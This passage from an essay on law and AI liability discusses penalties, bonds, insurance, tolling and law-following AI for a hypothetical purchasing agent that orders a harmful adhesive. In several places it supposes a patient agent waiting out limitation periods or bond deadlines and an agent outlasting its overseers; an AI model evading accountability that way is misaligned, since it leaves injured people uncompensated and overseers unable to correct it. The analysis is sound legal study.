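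| Interest on the penalty | Amount due in 2048 | Value to the owner in 2028 | Chance of paying needed to deter the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.7 million | $0.4 million | Even 100% isn't enough |
| 5%, compounded | $7.2 million | $1.1 million | 85% |
| 10%, simple | $8.1 million | $1.2 million | 75% |
| 10%, compounded | $18.2 million | $2.7 million | 33% |

Courts often award simple interest, which accrues only on the original sum and so falls far behind compound interest over 20 years. Some courts count it only from the day the claimant sues, which would leave out most of the wait in this case. Interest that ran from the date of the harm and compounded at the owner's discount rate would fully remove the advantage of paying late.

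Charging interest would not remove the advantage of never paying. With slow enforcement decay, interest at 10% raises this owner's expected loss from 0.8B to 1.9B, which is enough to deter them. With fast decay, the expected loss rises only from 0.4B to 0.5B. Interest also can't run from 2028 for somebody who becomes ill in 2040, so in a case like DuPont's, much of the interest would start long after the decision that caused the harm.

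Rewards for informers make a penalty more likely. Shapira and Zingales propose an environmental version of *qui tam*, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The best-known American law of this kind covers fraud against the government and usually gives the informer 15% to 30%. For DuPont's $16.5 million federal settlement in 2005, the reward would have been about $2.5 million to $5 million. That might have persuaded a chemist to speak up despite having few other employers nearby.

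An AI-run organization has few employees who could be rewarded for reporting misconduct, and its agents have no obvious use for a reward. Suppliers, contractors and former managers could still claim one. So could a company that specialized in searching old purchasing records, which would give someone outside the organization a reason to pay for re-examination. Rewards would probably also attract many weak accusations, which would burden honest companies too.

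Directors' duties are meant to get information to the people in charge. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that warns them of serious legal risks, and must not ignore the warnings. Shapira and Zingales want courts to adjust this duty. They conclude that DuPont's top managers, if they cared only about their own pay, would have chosen to pollute even if they had foreseen all the later press coverage. Directors who ignore a warning in 2028 breach their duty then, so they could be held liable while they still have careers to lose. For an AI-run company, the law would have to designate a person to receive the agent's warnings.

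Courts can already punish the destruction of evidence, as the judge did when DuPont's toxicologist destroyed his notes. But in American federal courts, the duty to keep files generally begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable, and the harshest sanctions for lost electronic records require intent to deprive the other side of them. The furniture maker deleted its logs on schedule, four years before anyone suspected a disease, so it would probably escape punishment. A legislature could close this gap for hazardous purchases by letting courts presume that a missing log would have shown the agent had the safety advice. Companies would then have a reason to keep those logs, and could still delete their workers' private messages.

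Shapira and Zingales also recommend "knowledge remedies", which make a wrongdoer produce or pay for information about the harm. DuPont's settlement did this by funding the study that linked PFOA to six diseases. They propose taxing secret settlements as well, because a company that pays one victim to keep quiet hides the facts from later victims.

### When there is no money left

With compound interest, the furniture maker's penalty grows to $18.2 million, which the company may not have. A company that can't pay its full penalty is judgment-proof. It can't lose more than it holds, so a larger penalty has no further effect. If the furniture maker has passed its profits to its owner and kept $500,000, even a penalty it is sure to face won't deter it from gaining $900,000.

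Patience makes the problem worse because a company can pay out its assets slowly and lawfully. Courts can reverse some payments that leave a company unable to pay its debts, but in most American states creditors have only about four years to challenge them. An AI-run company needs no factory or warehouse, so it could own very little for decades.

In the next table's example, the eleven workers sue in 2037 over losses of $2.7 million, and the company has $500,000 left. The bond holds $1 million, and the insurance policy pays up to $2 million.

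| Rules in force | Company owes | Workers collect |
|---|---|---|
| Claims expired in 2036 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Clock paused until the disease was discoverable | $2.7 million | $0.5 million |
| The same, with 5% interest from the end of 2030 | $3.8 million | $0.5 million |
| Paused clock and a bond | $2.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Paused clock and insurance | $2.7 million | $2.5 million |
| Paused clock, and a solvent buyer that inherits the debt | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |

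A bond is money that an operator deposits with someone else before the agent starts work. Of these tools, only a bond puts more of the operator's own money at risk from the beginning. If the furniture maker had $1.5 million to lose, a 60% chance of paying would deter it, assuming payment was immediate. If the deposit earns 4% in escrow and would earn 10% in the business, the bond costs $60,000 a year, a fifth of what the agent saves by using the cheaper adhesive. This cost would be hardest on small companies, and some would stop using agents for harmless work.

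American coal companies have had to post bonds for restoring mined land since 1977. Some states let large companies back this obligation with their own finances instead of outside money, which made the guarantee unreliable when several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A bond posted by an AI agent's operator would also be weak if it ended on a fixed date, such as after ten years, because a patient agent could wait for that date as it would for a limitation period. A regulator could instead return the money only after independent auditors have re-examined the agent's logs, so that an operator who had lost them would have to wait longer.

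Insurance can pay for old harm that the company no longer has the money to cover. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happened during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. Under such policies, American insurers paid for asbestos diseases decades after the exposure. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. If the furniture maker had this kind of policy and closed in 2032, workers who claimed in 2037 would get nothing from it unless somebody had bought an extension.

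But insurance pays victims without necessarily deterring anyone, because the insurer bears the loss. It deters only if careless operators pay higher premiums, and an insurer can't easily price the risk of a disease nobody has noticed. Most policies also exclude harm that the customer intended, so the workers might collect less if the owner had known about the vapor than if nobody had known.

Successor liability makes whoever takes over a business answer for its past harms. In the United States, a company that buys only the assets of a business is usually not liable, with exceptions for fraud and for a new company that merely continues the old one. Some states, including California, can also hold a buyer liable if it keeps making the same line of products. By analogy, a buyer that ran the furniture maker's agent with the same instructions, memory and customers would inherit its debts. This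 would stop an owner from escaping a debt by selling the business, but would not help if the business failed. A bankruptcy court could still approve a sale free of claims.

Every row except the first depends on tolling, which here means pausing the time limit until the workers could have discovered both the disease and its cause. American law has a close precedent in a 1986 federal rule on toxic substances. It prevents a state's limitation period for such injuries from starting before victims know, or should know, what caused them. But in 2014 the Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't override statutes of repose, the fixed outer limits on liability. North Carolina's ten-year limit could therefore bar a claim by landowners who learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, because the company responsible had sold the site 22 years earlier.

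A tolling rule for AI harms would have to override such limits explicitly. It would also have to cover people who know they lost something but can't see that an agent was responsible, such as a job applicant who received an ordinary rejection letter. One solution is to let an operator start the limitation period by telling the people affected that an agent made the decision and where its records are. Operators who wanted old matters to end would then have a reason to disclose them.

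### Can a penalty deter an AI agent at all?

All of these tools assume that somebody responds to the threat of losing money. An owner might, but *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent has no license or livelihood to lose. If so, it seems simpler to hold the developer responsible or to build legal duties into the agent. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article that O'Keefe co-wrote, argues for designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for want those actions taken.

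This approach has a clear advantage over any late penalty. An agent that refuses in 2028 prevents the disease, regardless of how patient it is or whether anyone will remember the order in 2037.

O'Keefe doesn't treat built-in duties as a substitute for legal ones. Under what he calls the Fictive Approach, an agent breaks the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. He concedes that this approach is easy to adopt and close to how people already talk. But it fails for laws that only an AI system could break, such as a ban on erasing its own stored memory or a duty to register each new copy of itself. Those duties would matter most for an agent able to outlast its overseers.

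He therefore prefers to make agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. This would also help victims get compensation from a person who can pay. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act only if the employee had a duty and breached it. Courts could apply that rule to AI agents only if the agents had duties to breach.

Built-in duties have gaps that penalties on owners could cover. The adhesive order may have broken no rule in 2028, since the data sheet only recommended ventilation. If so, an agent that refuses illegal orders would still have placed it. An owner can also replace a model that follows the law with one that doesn't, or retrain a downloaded model to remove its restraint. And developers can't yet show that training has given a model the aims they intended, as Jurkovic and colleagues found.

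Making the developer liable leaves a similar gap, because developers can run out of money or close before a slow harm appears. They would also pay for choices they didn't make, such as the furniture maker's decision to let an agent buy chemicals without a safety check. Each party could instead be liable for what it controlled, with the developer responsible for how the model behaves and the company for the agent's instructions, permissions and logs. That division requires a record of who controlled what in 2028.

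Penalties can affect an agent, since a smaller budget makes most goals harder to reach. If nobody planned the harm, the company can include the expected cost of illness in the costs that the agent minimizes. An 18% chance of a $2.7 million penalty adds $486,000 to the expected cost of an adhesive that saves $900,000, so the agent would still buy it. If the company instead entered the workers' full expected losses of $2.7 million, the agent would choose the old adhesive, or pay for fans if they cost less.
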